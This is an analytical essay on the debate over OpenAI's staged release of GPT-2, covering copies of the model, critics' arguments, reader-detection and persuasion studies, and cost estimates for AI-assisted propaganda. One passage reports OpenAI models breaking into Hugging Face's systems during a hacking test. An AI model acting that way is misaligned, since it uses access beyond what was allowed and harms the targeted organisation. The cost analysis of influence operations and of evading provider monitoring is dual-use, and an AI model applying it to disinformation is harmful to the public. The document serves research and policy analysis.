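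GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better and the previous best was 99. Zelikman cited this result to answer critics who saw nothing new in GPT-2, because the test requires a model to keep track of a whole passage. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-2's advance, since nobody had published a LAMBADA score for Transformer-XL, a similar model from Google. Still, the result fits the common impression that GPT-2 stayed on a subject much longer than earlier programs had. Zelikman agreed with the critics that the method was not new and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power, but he thought it was worth knowing how far those alone could go.

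Hugh Zhang, an editor at the same magazine, argued that the text wasn't good enough to misuse. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he noted that OpenAI had hand-picked both the unicorn prompt and the best response to it. Odd details seem to belong in a story about English-speaking unicorns. Even so, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and are "four-horned" in the next. Zhang also looked at unselected outputs, but he later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

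Zhang's main argument was that the best defence against a technology for deceiving people is public knowledge, because the technology loses most of its power once everybody knows what it can do. People worried about Photoshop when it appeared, and then learned to distrust photographs. Nuclear weapons are different, because restricting access to uranium protects people from them and knowing about them doesn't. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible, and that releasing the model would help.

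Zelikman replied that people mostly use pictures to back up what they have been told in words. If they had to distrust the words too, they would need another way of deciding whom to believe online. He considered verified identities, closed networks of trusted acquaintances and a minimum length for posts, and found serious drawbacks in all of them. The two writers' positions were fairly close in practice, as Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

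### How hard GPT-2 was to copy

The value of withholding GPT-2 depended on how quickly somebody else could train and publish an equivalent. The day after the announcement, Howard used public prices to estimate the cost of training one. He assumed it would take 80 graphics processors about a month and cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight processors instead would cost about $20,000, but training would take ten months.

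Several groups trained models of this size or larger within seven months. Shevlane traced who built them and what they decided to publish.

| Model | Announced in 2019 | Developer | Parameters | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Similar to the full GPT-2 | Training code and smaller versions; the largest in September |
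| Connor Leahy's copy | June | A student in Munich | 1.5 billion | Not the full model |
| Megatron | August | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Training code only |
| OpenGPT-2 | August | Brown University students | 1.5 billion | The full model |
| CTRL | September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | The full model |

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown with no experience of language modelling built a copy of GPT-2 by adapting Grover's code and gathering web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had. They valued the computing at about $50,000. Their model scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests and better than the next size down. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth of computing, most of it wasted. The students had trained ten models, and the first turned out to be the best. He thought a frugal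 person could do it for less than $10,000, with more than a month of training.

Google provided the computing for free. Gokaslan said Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its own AI chips, and that large models like GPT-2 were good advertising. Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. Students could copy GPT-2, as Lipton's argument implied, but having a sponsor helped a great deal. The students' collection of web text was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

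Leahy spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using free computing from Google that he valued at $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem magical and forbidden, which made copying it more attractive. When he announced that he would publish his version, Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's developers called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy accepted their point but still planned to publish.

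Leahy changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much direct harm, but that it was more important for laboratories to learn not to rush, because future AI systems would be far more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once, since he didn't want to be known as the first person to break the new norm. His copy was weaker than the original, but he wrote in his *Addendum* that releasing it would undermine his message either way. The warning about misuse hadn't persuaded him, but this long-term argument did, even though it conceded most of what the critics said about GPT-2.

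Other developers made different compromises. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought the greatest danger was withholding large models, because researchers could then neither study them nor develop countermeasures. He held back the largest version at first to avoid annoying people, but when researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them. Salesforce published CTRL in full. Its users could choose the style of the output, including that of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Critics had doubted that GPT-2 was useful to propagandists because it was hard to steer. CTRL was therefore arguably better suited to misuse than the model OpenAI was still withholding.

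Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. It delayed abusers from downloading a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. Some companies cooperated even though they disagreed with OpenAI about the risk. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were overestimating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its staff. Nvidia kept Megatron to itself to avoid bad publicity, according to a senior member of OpenAI.

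So Lipton was right that others could do the work, but wrong that withholding the model would achieve nothing. Clark's suspicion that withholding the model encouraged copying is harder to assess. Leahy's account supports it, and the Brown students were openly trying to prove a point. But Google and Nvidia wanted to promote their chips and would have had a reason to encourage large models anyway.

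### Claims of danger and claims of credit

Withholding a model is useful only if the laboratory can identify abilities that are both risky and not already widely available. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. AI research seldom offers clear cases, partly because most of the credit for a paper goes to its first and last authors, so few researchers want to spend years on a project with a large team. Instead, progress comes in small steps across many papers, and it's hard to say which step produced a new and risky ability.

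The discussion of harm was also narrower because it had to focus on what was new about GPT-2. A government could use GPT-2 to sort and summarise its citizens' messages, for instance, but Google's BERT, an earlier language model, could do this about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance. OpenAI's warnings were mainly about writing because that was the only area where GPT-2 was clearly ahead.

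A warning about a new ability also sounds like a claim to a breakthrough, so researchers who already resented company laboratories' publicity heard OpenAI's warning as a boast. But a warning can benefit the company that issues it and still be true. An honest laboratory and a self-promoting one might write much the same announcement, so only evidence from outside the announcement can distinguish them. Gardner's complaint about access and Clark's regret about missing experiments therefore matter more than speculation about motives.

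Critics can also add to the hype. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product's power without question and turns the promised benefits into dangers. The newspaper headlines about GPT-2 fit this description well.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, revived the charge against OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, Thickstun described OpenAI's account as part of "the same messaging campaign that began with the announcement of GPT-2". In his reading, OpenAI was openly warning that the technology was dangerous while implying that it was powerful and therefore deserved large investments and a privileged position under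 regulation.

But the break-in was real, and Hugging Face had made it public five days before OpenAI did. Thickstun also told the newspaper that language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws. This supports a narrower version of the charge, about how OpenAI frames its announcements, but is little evidence of whether its models are dangerous. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws a similar contrast between GPT-2 and the model Anthropic withheld in 2026, for which the company could cite thousands of software vulnerabilities as evidence.

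### Stochastic parrots and a different list of harms

Other critics accepted that language models were dangerous but thought developers were worrying about the wrong things. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made this case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how words combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers find meaning in the output because people are used to text whose writer meant something by it.

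Their list starts with harms that arise before anyone misuses a model. Training one takes a lot of energy, and the communities that climate change hurts most are the least likely to benefit from English-language software. Text from the web overrepresents the people who write most online, so a model trained on it absorbs their prejudices. The training datasets are also too large to document properly. Finally, people may trust a model's mistakes because they read fluently. The researchers cited the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them."

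These harms don't require exceptional writing or a malicious user, so critics could point to them in systems that companies were already using. That makes the argument harder to dismiss as speculation than OpenAI's warnings about propaganda. But the two lists overlap. The 2019 post mentioned biased language among its concerns, the GPT-3 paper has sections on bias and energy use, and Bender and her colleagues also discussed how extremists might use generated text to attract recruits.

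Calling the models parrots is a weaker guide to what they could do. A spammer doesn't care whether a model understands its messages, as long as they work. If a model writes a correct program for a new problem, the program runs regardless of how one describes the process that produced it. Researchers can test whether early models could only recombine familiar text or could also solve unfamiliar problems.

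### Understated

A professor at Northwestern University who had published on machine learning in the 1980s commented on Lipton's post. The professor thanked Lipton for correcting the hype, but admitted to having had no idea that programs could now write such long, coherent passages, and suggested that Lipton might have lost some perspective on how remarkable this was. Howard also noticed that academics were saying there was nothing to see, while every layperson he spoke to about GPT-2 was stunned. He thought the academics were missing the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step in developing a technology.

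The reaction to GPT-3 in May 2020 was quieter. The essayist Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis* that the paper had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers", and that much of the limited public discussion was snide and dismissive. He urged people to read the model's samples, because the usual tests missed much of what it could do.

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, made the most careful version of this complaint in a 2021 paper, later published as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He argued that researchers trying to counter hype often played down their own field's successes, and that this had led to many misleading or false statements about the technology's limits. One common mistake was to cite an old system's failures as if they applied to current ones. In 2017, for example, two researchers confused reading-comprehension programs by adding irrelevant sentences to the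 passages. Other papers kept citing the result as a general weakness after newer models had become much better at the same test.

Bowman thought that experts who understate what a system can do lose credibility with people who can see it working, and then find it harder to win support for dealing with present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thought they leave society less prepared for the effects of later, much more capable systems.

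The argument that OpenAI understated the future rests more on the trend across model sizes than on GPT-2's samples. Performance had improved steadily from the smallest version to the largest, and Clark recalled that the staff looked at GPT-2 and saw all the larger models that could follow it. Yet the four misuses OpenAI listed publicly all involved writing, not software that could program or break into computers. Someone who used the list to prepare for the next decade would have planned for spam and propaganda but missed many other risks.

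This reading benefits from hindsight. In 2019 nobody could be sure that the trend would continue, and a critic who judged GPT-2 by its output was using the best evidence available. Bowman's argument is also about the accuracy of scientific claims, so it counts equally against overstating what models can do, and it doesn't show that any particular early model had unnoticed abilities. Greater abilities also don't automatically bring greater harm. Clark's retrospective suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the harm, even though later models were far more capable.

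### Where the readings part

Part of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can determine how many months of open research are worth giving up to rehearse caution. The spread of restricted releases doesn't settle this either. By April 2026 leading companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models, as CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) notes, but they might have done so without the example of GPT-2. The rest of the disagreement is about six questions of fact, for which the readings predict different answers.

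| Question about the early models | If the warnings were exaggerated | If they were early but sound | If they were understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality of text:** did it pass as human and change minds? | Errors usually gave it away | Short or selected texts passed | It often matched human writing |
| **Use at scale:** could people run large campaigns with it? | Checking the output cost too much | Misuse grew as models became reliable and easy to use | Serious misuse was already practical |
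| **Reasoning:** could the models solve unfamiliar problems? | They mostly recombined familiar text | They were weak but improved with size | They were better than critics allowed |
| **Hidden ability:** did poor questioning conceal what they could do? | Better prompts made little difference | Better prompts helped with some tasks | Better prompts revealed major abilities |
| **Autonomy:** could they carry out long tasks alone? | They couldn't, and the warnings implied otherwise | They couldn't, but later models could | Important parts of the ability were already there |
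| **Timing:** when did the abilities arrive? | Much later than developers suggested, or never | Later than expected, but within a few years | Soon, along with others that nobody had listed |

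## Whether the text passed as human and changed minds

When OpenAI warned about fake news, it assumed that a language model could write text that readers would think a person had written, and that this text could change their minds. These are different abilities, since people ignore most of what other people write, and an obviously automated message can still start a rumour. Researchers tested both abilities on GPT-2 and GPT-3, mostly by paying members of the public to read a short text and answer questions about it. The choice of question mattered a great deal, because someone who called a story credible might still have recognised it as machine-written if warned to check, and may not have changed their opinions after reading it.

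### Hand-picked stories about a seized ship

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate, ran the first of the Cornell experiments on GPT-2 between July and September 2019. They gave the model the opening lines of a New York Times article about North Korea's protest over a cargo ship seized by the United States and let it write the rest. Solaiman and colleagues report that each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations, and that the researchers kept the three or four most readable from each set. Kreps and McCain recruited about 500 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read either the real article or a generated one and rated its credibility.

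Readers called the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They called stories from the two larger models credible around 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to the real article's. One story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

Kreps and McCain later published this experiment and two others in an article with Miles Brundage of OpenAI. According to the article's *Appendix* (2020), they discarded stories with bad grammar, wrong job titles or sudden changes of subject. One faulty output switched from North Korea to a "glorious Easter cake".

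The selection was less strict than this suggests. The researchers give two examples of the errors they filtered out: a congressman who chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" that doesn't exist, and a claim that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the stories they list as shown to readers. In another story from the same 355-million-parameter model, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations" and preparations for a nuclear test. If about two-thirds of readers found such stories credible, the result reflects how casually people read as well as how well GPT-2 wrote.

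The experiment has other limits. Every story continued the same article and began with its real opening, which in the longer version gave readers about 90 words of professional journalism before any of GPT-2's text. The researchers also didn't ask readers whether a computer had written the story, so they measured trust rather than detection.

### The same test without hand-picking

In October 2019, Kreps and McCain repeated the test without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version of GPT-2 from the first sentence of the same article. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last lines, but never discarded a whole story. For each version, about 200 people each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10, on which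 answering "somewhat" to all three questions would produce a 7.

The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. A typical unselected story from the full model therefore came close to "somewhat" credible. The difference between the two largest models was too small to be statistically reliable, although readers thought 19 out of 200 stories from the full model were perfect, compared with 14 from the smaller one.

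It's hard to tell how much the hand-picking had helped, because the second test used a new scale and didn't include the real article for comparison. The test does show that GPT-2's unselected output was not hopeless, and that average quality rose more between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that choosing only the best stories had partly hidden such differences in quality between the models.

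In their comments, many readers said they couldn't follow the logic and some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human. One complained that a story described the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars", and another noticed that a story had wrongly left the United States out of the UN Security Council. Some readers who noticed errors still rated the story as credible because the events seemed plausible. One explained that "all bets are off with Trump as president". Kreps and McCain concluded in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers can spot factual and grammatical errors in generated text and still believe the story is authentic.

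### OpenAI's quiz for GPT-3

In 2020, GPT-3's developers gave readers a harder task by asking them whether a person or a machine had written each of 25 articles. The articles were about 200 words long, and roughly half were real. For the rest, a model wrote five versions from the headline and subtitle of a real story on the news site Newser, and a program kept the version closest in length to the original. Readers answered on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

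The developers recruited about 80 Americans for each of eight model sizes. To check that readers were paying attention, they gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model, which was given no example articles and generated words more randomly.

| Model that wrote the articles | Correct answers, leaving out "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, 160 million parameters | 86% |
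| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% |

Guessing alone would score about 50%, so these figures overstate how well readers could tell the articles apart. If readers recognise a share r of the articles and guess the rest, getting half of the guesses right, they score r + (1 − r)/2, or (1 + r)/2. By this calculation, a score of 86% means that readers recognised 72% of the articles, and 52% means that they recognised only 4%. The margin of error for GPT-3 ran from 49% to 54%, which includes 50%, so readers may not have been able to tell the difference at all.

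Readers became worse at recognising machine-written news between the smallest ordinary model and GPT-3, and more than half of that decline had already happened at 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the full GPT-2 has. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on GPT-3's larger dataset, so its score doesn't directly measure GPT-2. Still, it suggests that short machine-written news was becoming hard to recognise well before models reached GPT-3's size.

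The developers then tried longer articles. They took 12 world news stories from Reuters and had GPT-3 write versions that averaged about 500 words. To encourage careful reading, they showed each article in stages and added comprehension questions. Readers were right about the bad model's articles 88% of the time and about GPT-3's 52% of the time, as before.

Some articles were much more convincing than others. Only 12% of readers correctly identified GPT-3's story about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. The easiest article to identify was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's promise to wear the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony. In it, a television host tells Phoenix three times in a row that he can change his mind. Even so, only 61% of readers identified it correctly.

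Readers weren't allowed to look anything up during the quiz, which gave GPT-3 an important advantage. GPT-3 had only a headline and subtitle to work from, so it had to invent the details, and the developers acknowledged that factual errors could give it away. A journalist or a suspicious reader could have checked whether the quoted people existed. The results apply to casual news readers, who rarely check such details.

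### Teaching readers what to look for

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark, Tal August and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI ran an independent test on more kinds of writing. They recruited 780 people through Mechanical Turk, and each person judged five passages, which were either stories, local news articles or recipes. The generated passages came from the full GPT-2 for half the readers and from GPT-3 for the other half. Both models received three examples to imitate.

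Readers distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing with 57.9% accuracy, significantly better than guessing. With GPT-3, accuracy fell to 49.9%. It fell most for stories, perhaps because many readers assumed that machines couldn't be creative. One reader thought a GPT-3 story must be human because a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

About two-thirds of the answers in the GPT-3 groups were "human", although half the passages came from the model. In a sample of 150 explanations, readers mentioned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, almost twice as often as content. Focusing on form was a poor strategy because the model rarely made spelling mistakes. Readers also disagreed about whether a grammatical error proved that the author was a human or a machine.

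The researchers then tried three quick forms of training on 1,170 new readers. One group received written advice to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar. Another practised on three passages, with the answer and an explanation after each. The last group compared human and generated passages side by side. Overall accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with practice and 53% with side-by-side comparison, but only the improvement from practice was statistically significant.

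| Kind of text | GPT-2, untrained readers | GPT-3, untrained readers | GPT-3, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| Local news | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |

Practice changed how people read the passages more than it changed their scores. Afterward, half of the reasons they gave for their judgments were about content, up from a quarter, but they still disagreed about which passages were machine-written.

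Longer preparation seems to help more, at least with GPT-2. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others in which trained readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a text 71.4% of the time. According to Solaiman and colleagues, these readers were university students who first worked through several examples as a group, while untrained Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance. Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues built a tool that shows readers how predictable each word is according to a language model, because generated text tends to use more predictable words. The tool raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Both experiments predate GPT-3, and software alone could do better than either group of readers on GPT-2's text.

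Clark and colleagues cut every passage at the first sentence ending after 100 words, so readers had little chance to notice when a story became incoherent. They also paid participants a flat $1.25 for the whole task, which rewarded speed, and rejected the work of nearly a fifth of the participants across their experiments. These readers are a reasonable stand-in for people scrolling through social media, but not for an editor deciding whether to print a letter.

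### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Zurich researchers Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested whether people could tell if a tweet was true and if a person had written it. They collected 220 tweets on 11 subjects that attract false claims, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and each half contained equal numbers of accurate and false tweets. They analysed answers from 697 people, most in the UK, Australia, Canada, the United States and Ireland.

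| Average share of correct answers | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an accurate tweet as accurate | 72% | 84% |
| Recognising a false tweet as false | 92% | 89% |
| Recognising who wrote the tweet | 63% | 37% |

On average, readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a text 50% of the time, the same as guessing, because they tended to assume that a person had written everything. They rated their ability to spot AI-written text at 2.69 out of 5 before the test and 1.70 afterwards, though they had not seen their results.

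The title's claim about disinformation rests on a small difference. Readers mistook 11% of GPT-3's false tweets for accurate ones, compared with 8% of false tweets by people. GPT-3's advantage was much larger with accurate tweets, which readers judged correctly more often and about eight seconds faster than accurate tweets by people. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to understand.

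These scores measure whether people could recognise a false claim. Someone who correctly labels a flat-Earth tweet as false probably already knew that the Earth is round. To find out whether generated text changes opinions, researchers have to compare people's views with and without reading it.

### GPT-2 and opinions on immigration

Kreps, McCain and Brundage tried to measure whether GPT-2's text could pass as human and change minds in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In September 2019 they showed 1,506 people a story about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Some read the original from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News. Others read a version that the full GPT-2 model had written from the original's first sentence, with or without a warning that it might contain false information and AI-generated content. Two people had ranked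 20 outputs by quality so that the researchers could use the best.

The stories had little effect on readers' policy views. Republicans strongly supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever story they had read. The warning made people less likely to believe the story but didn't change their views on the wall.

The result is weaker evidence against persuasion than it first appears. The researchers split the 1,506 people into nine groups of about 167, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Every group read something about the caravan, so there was no comparison group that read no story. Immigration was also one of the subjects Americans were least likely to change their minds about. GPT-2 had been continuing news reports, which weren't designed to argue for anything. One of its chosen stories suddenly introduced the Ukrainian president, and another referred to law enforcement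 "inside NASA".

A propagandist may not need to change minds. Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 US election, was trying to deepen existing views. Another possible aim is to produce so much noise that people stop paying attention to the news. A survey measuring whether people had switched sides would not detect either effect.

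### GPT-3 as an advocate

The first substantial evidence that GPT-3 could change opinions came from *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Researchers had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, then selected the best ones and showed them to survey respondents. The share of people who opposed sanctions was twice as high after they had read five messages against them.

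A doubling can mean that many people changed their minds or only a few, depending on the starting point. Press accounts also differ on the survey's size. IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* gives 1,171 Americans, while Infosecurity Magazine gives around 1,700. Still, the contrast with GPT-2 makes sense, because these messages openly argued for a position and most Americans had probably thought less about sanctions on China than about immigration.

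Micah Musser, one of the CSET researchers, concluded from the result that GPT-3 might not need to be particularly good, because a mass of mediocre arguments could have a similar effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The survey showed that short, selected messages could influence people who had agreed to read them, but it did not show that a flood of unselected messages would influence people who could scroll past.

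The most realistic comparison used actual propaganda. In *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (PNAS Nexus, February 2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six English-language articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

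Stanford HAI's policy brief *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* describes how the experiment separated persuasion from existing beliefs. The researchers reduced each article to one central claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Before showing any articles, they asked each respondent about four of the six claims, chosen at random. The respondent then read an article on each of the other two subjects, written by either GPT-3 or the propagandists, and said whether they agreed with its claim. The researchers could therefore compare people who had read an article on each claim with people who hadn't.

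Stanford HAI (2024) reports that GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive and nearly as compelling as the real propaganda. They became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the prompt, selected the best articles, or did both, and under some conditions they matched the original propaganda.

This is stronger evidence than a high credibility rating, because it compares readers with non-readers and uses material that propagandists actually published. It doesn't show that GPT-3 can change anyone's mind, though, since few Americans would have had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for the wall. Accepting a new factual claim is easier than abandoning a long-held political view, which probably explains much of the difference from the GPT-2 experiment on immigration. Real propaganda is also a modest standard, since some of it may be badly written. But it is the right standard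 for judging OpenAI's warning, because a propagandist who wants to save money only needs a model that does as well as the current staff.

Goldstein told Hanks, the editor of the news site The Debrief, that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI. The respondents in his experiment read each article because the researchers showed it to them. A real campaign has to get people to notice its articles, and those people may also see opposing ones.

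### Accuracy, length and control

By 2020, GPT-3 could write a few hundred words that ordinary readers couldn't distinguish from a person's. On this point, the people who accused OpenAI of exaggerating were wrong about GPT-3 and only partly right about GPT-2. Untrained readers did slightly better than chance at identifying GPT-2's text, but they often trusted it when they had no reason to suspect a machine had written it. OpenAI's 2019 claim that its samples felt close to human quality was fair for the better ones. The models remained much weaker in three respects that casual readers seldom noticed.

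The models often got facts wrong. GPT-2 invented committees and misidentified officials, and GPT-3 had to make up any details missing from the headline it was given. Spitale and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to judge the accuracy of the human-written tweets in their collection. It recognised 64% of the accurate ones, compared with 72% for the human respondents. An honest newspaper couldn't publish the models' text without checking it thoroughly. Errors matter less to a propagandist, as CSET's researchers observed, although an invented official or institution gives fact-checkers an easy way to expose a story.

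There is less evidence about longer texts. Readers in the detection tests saw tweets, passages of just over 100 words or articles of up to about 500 words. None of the experiments tested whether GPT-3 could sustain a convincing argument over several thousand words, and its developers had already admitted that long passages sometimes lost coherence. CSET's researchers rated GPT-3 as excellent at writing varied short messages on a theme with little human help. It also did well at medium-length stories, but needed fine-tuning to do so consistently. The weaknesses they noticed included a lack of focus in its narratives.

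Controlling the message was perhaps the biggest practical difficulty. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right. Each version quickly picked up its source's vocabulary and usually its opinions. But the far-right version once produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual attacks on Islam. The researchers traced this partly to a manifesto that set out arguments against Christianity to refute them; GPT-2 had learned the arguments but did not reliably distinguish those a text supported from those it opposed.

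GPT-3 was easier to direct, but still unreliable. When Spitale and colleagues asked it for false tweets, it produced them in 80 of 102 attempts, and they left the failures out of their survey. CSET's team found that GPT-3 tended to produce extreme views and used racist stereotypes when asked for messages aimed at particular groups. For the most demanding tasks, such as changing people's opinions, the team relied on a person to write the request and choose among the results. They concluded that GPT-3 wouldn't replace everyone in a disinformation operation, but could help the remaining staff produce far more messages of moderate to high quality.

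## Whether misuse could run at scale, and whether it did

Researchers who met in October 2020 to discuss GPT-3 couldn't agree whether it was a cheaper way to produce disinformation than human labour. According to Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, one side thought human labour might still be cheaper, and the other thought automation was already much cheaper. Both sides wanted somebody to work out the costs. Someone who wants ten thousand posts has to pay a person to read the model's drafts, and if too many are bad, it's cheaper to write the posts by hand. This matters less to a propagandist with one article to publish, who can throw away nine bad drafts.

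### The cost of discarding bad posts

Musser, one of the CSET researchers who had tested GPT-3, started *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) with what Russian propaganda organisations had paid their staff. Job advertisements and press investigations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost over those ranges is about $0.44 per hand-written post.

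With a language model, the worker requests and reviews posts instead of writing them. Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person can write in an hour. Let α be how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c the computing cost of one post and p the share of posts that are usable. Reviewing one post then costs w/(αL) + c. The worker has to go through 1/p posts on average to find a usable one, so the model saves money when

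(w/(αL) + c) × 1/p < w/L

Computing costs only about a cent, so the model saves money roughly when α > 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, for example, more than a quarter of the model's posts must be usable.

The table is for a propagandist who needs 10,000 usable posts. It is based on the assumptions that reviewing a post is five times as fast as writing one, which is within Musser's range of two to ten, and that each generated post costs one cent.

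| Method | Posts to read | Posts to discard | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | None | None | $4,400 |
| Model with 25% usable posts | 40,000 | 30,000 | $3,900 |
| Model with 50% usable posts | 20,000 | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| Model with 99% usable posts | 10,101 | 101 | $1,000 |

GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time, so the worker discards about one post for every post the campaign uses. The campaign still costs less than half as much as writing the posts by hand.

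When 99% of posts are usable, almost all of the remaining cost is wages. Brown and colleagues were describing this case when they argued that even a bot with only 1% incoherent posts needs a person to filter them. In the example, the propagandist pays about $890 for someone to find 101 bad posts, or nearly $9 each. That may be worth paying if one absurd post could expose a carefully built false identity. A spammer would probably publish everything unreviewed for about $100. Musser also thinks full automation could suit a campaign that only aims to distract people. The need for a human filter therefore limited careful operations much more than crude ones.

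Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of wages, speeds and computing costs. On average, a model became worth using when 25% of its posts were usable, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. Most of the uncertainty came from review speed, which Musser estimated from studies of programmers using AI tools. GPT-2's rate of 50% is well above that average but near the top of the range, so a propagandist with slow reviewers might have saved nothing. GPT-3 was probably above the break-even point for short texts. In Goldstein's propaganda experiment, 16 of the 18 articles GPT-3 wrote were relevant to the intended claim, although Musser acknowledges that relevance is a low standard.

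A campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million on average by using a model whose output was usable 75% of the time. Musser estimates from Twitter's published data that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had together posted more than 10 million times by December 2021. But some campaigns were already heavily automated. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automatic quotations from the Quran, and a language model couldn't have made those much cheaper.

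The calculation also leaves out the cost of maintaining fake accounts and finding an audience, which can exceed the cost of writing. So a propaganda agency might save most of its writing budget but only a small part of its total budget.

Musser's model also lets us estimate how much OpenAI's control over GPT-3 was worth. Suppose the company bans a propagandist's account whenever it detects misuse, and getting a new one takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If 75% of GPT-3's posts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, OpenAI would need about a 4% chance of detecting each post to make the propagandist stop using GPT-3. But if the propagandist can download a slightly worse model, with 70% usable posts, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, because beyond that the propagandist would switch. Monitoring was therefore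 most useful while nothing comparable to GPT-3 was free to download.

Jeremy Howard expected the most serious abuser of GPT-2 to be a foreign power that trained its own model. Musser estimates that training one would rarely be worth the money once free models were good enough to adapt. At GPT-3's estimated training cost of $4.6 million, it would make sense only for someone planning to produce at least about 410 million posts.

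### A trial on a government website

In October 2019 Weiss, a Harvard student, tested the astroturfing that Eric Zelikman had warned about. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released when it announced the model in February. Weiss fine-tuned it on 18,896 comments that people had submitted to earlier consultations on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model then generated about 179,000 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho.

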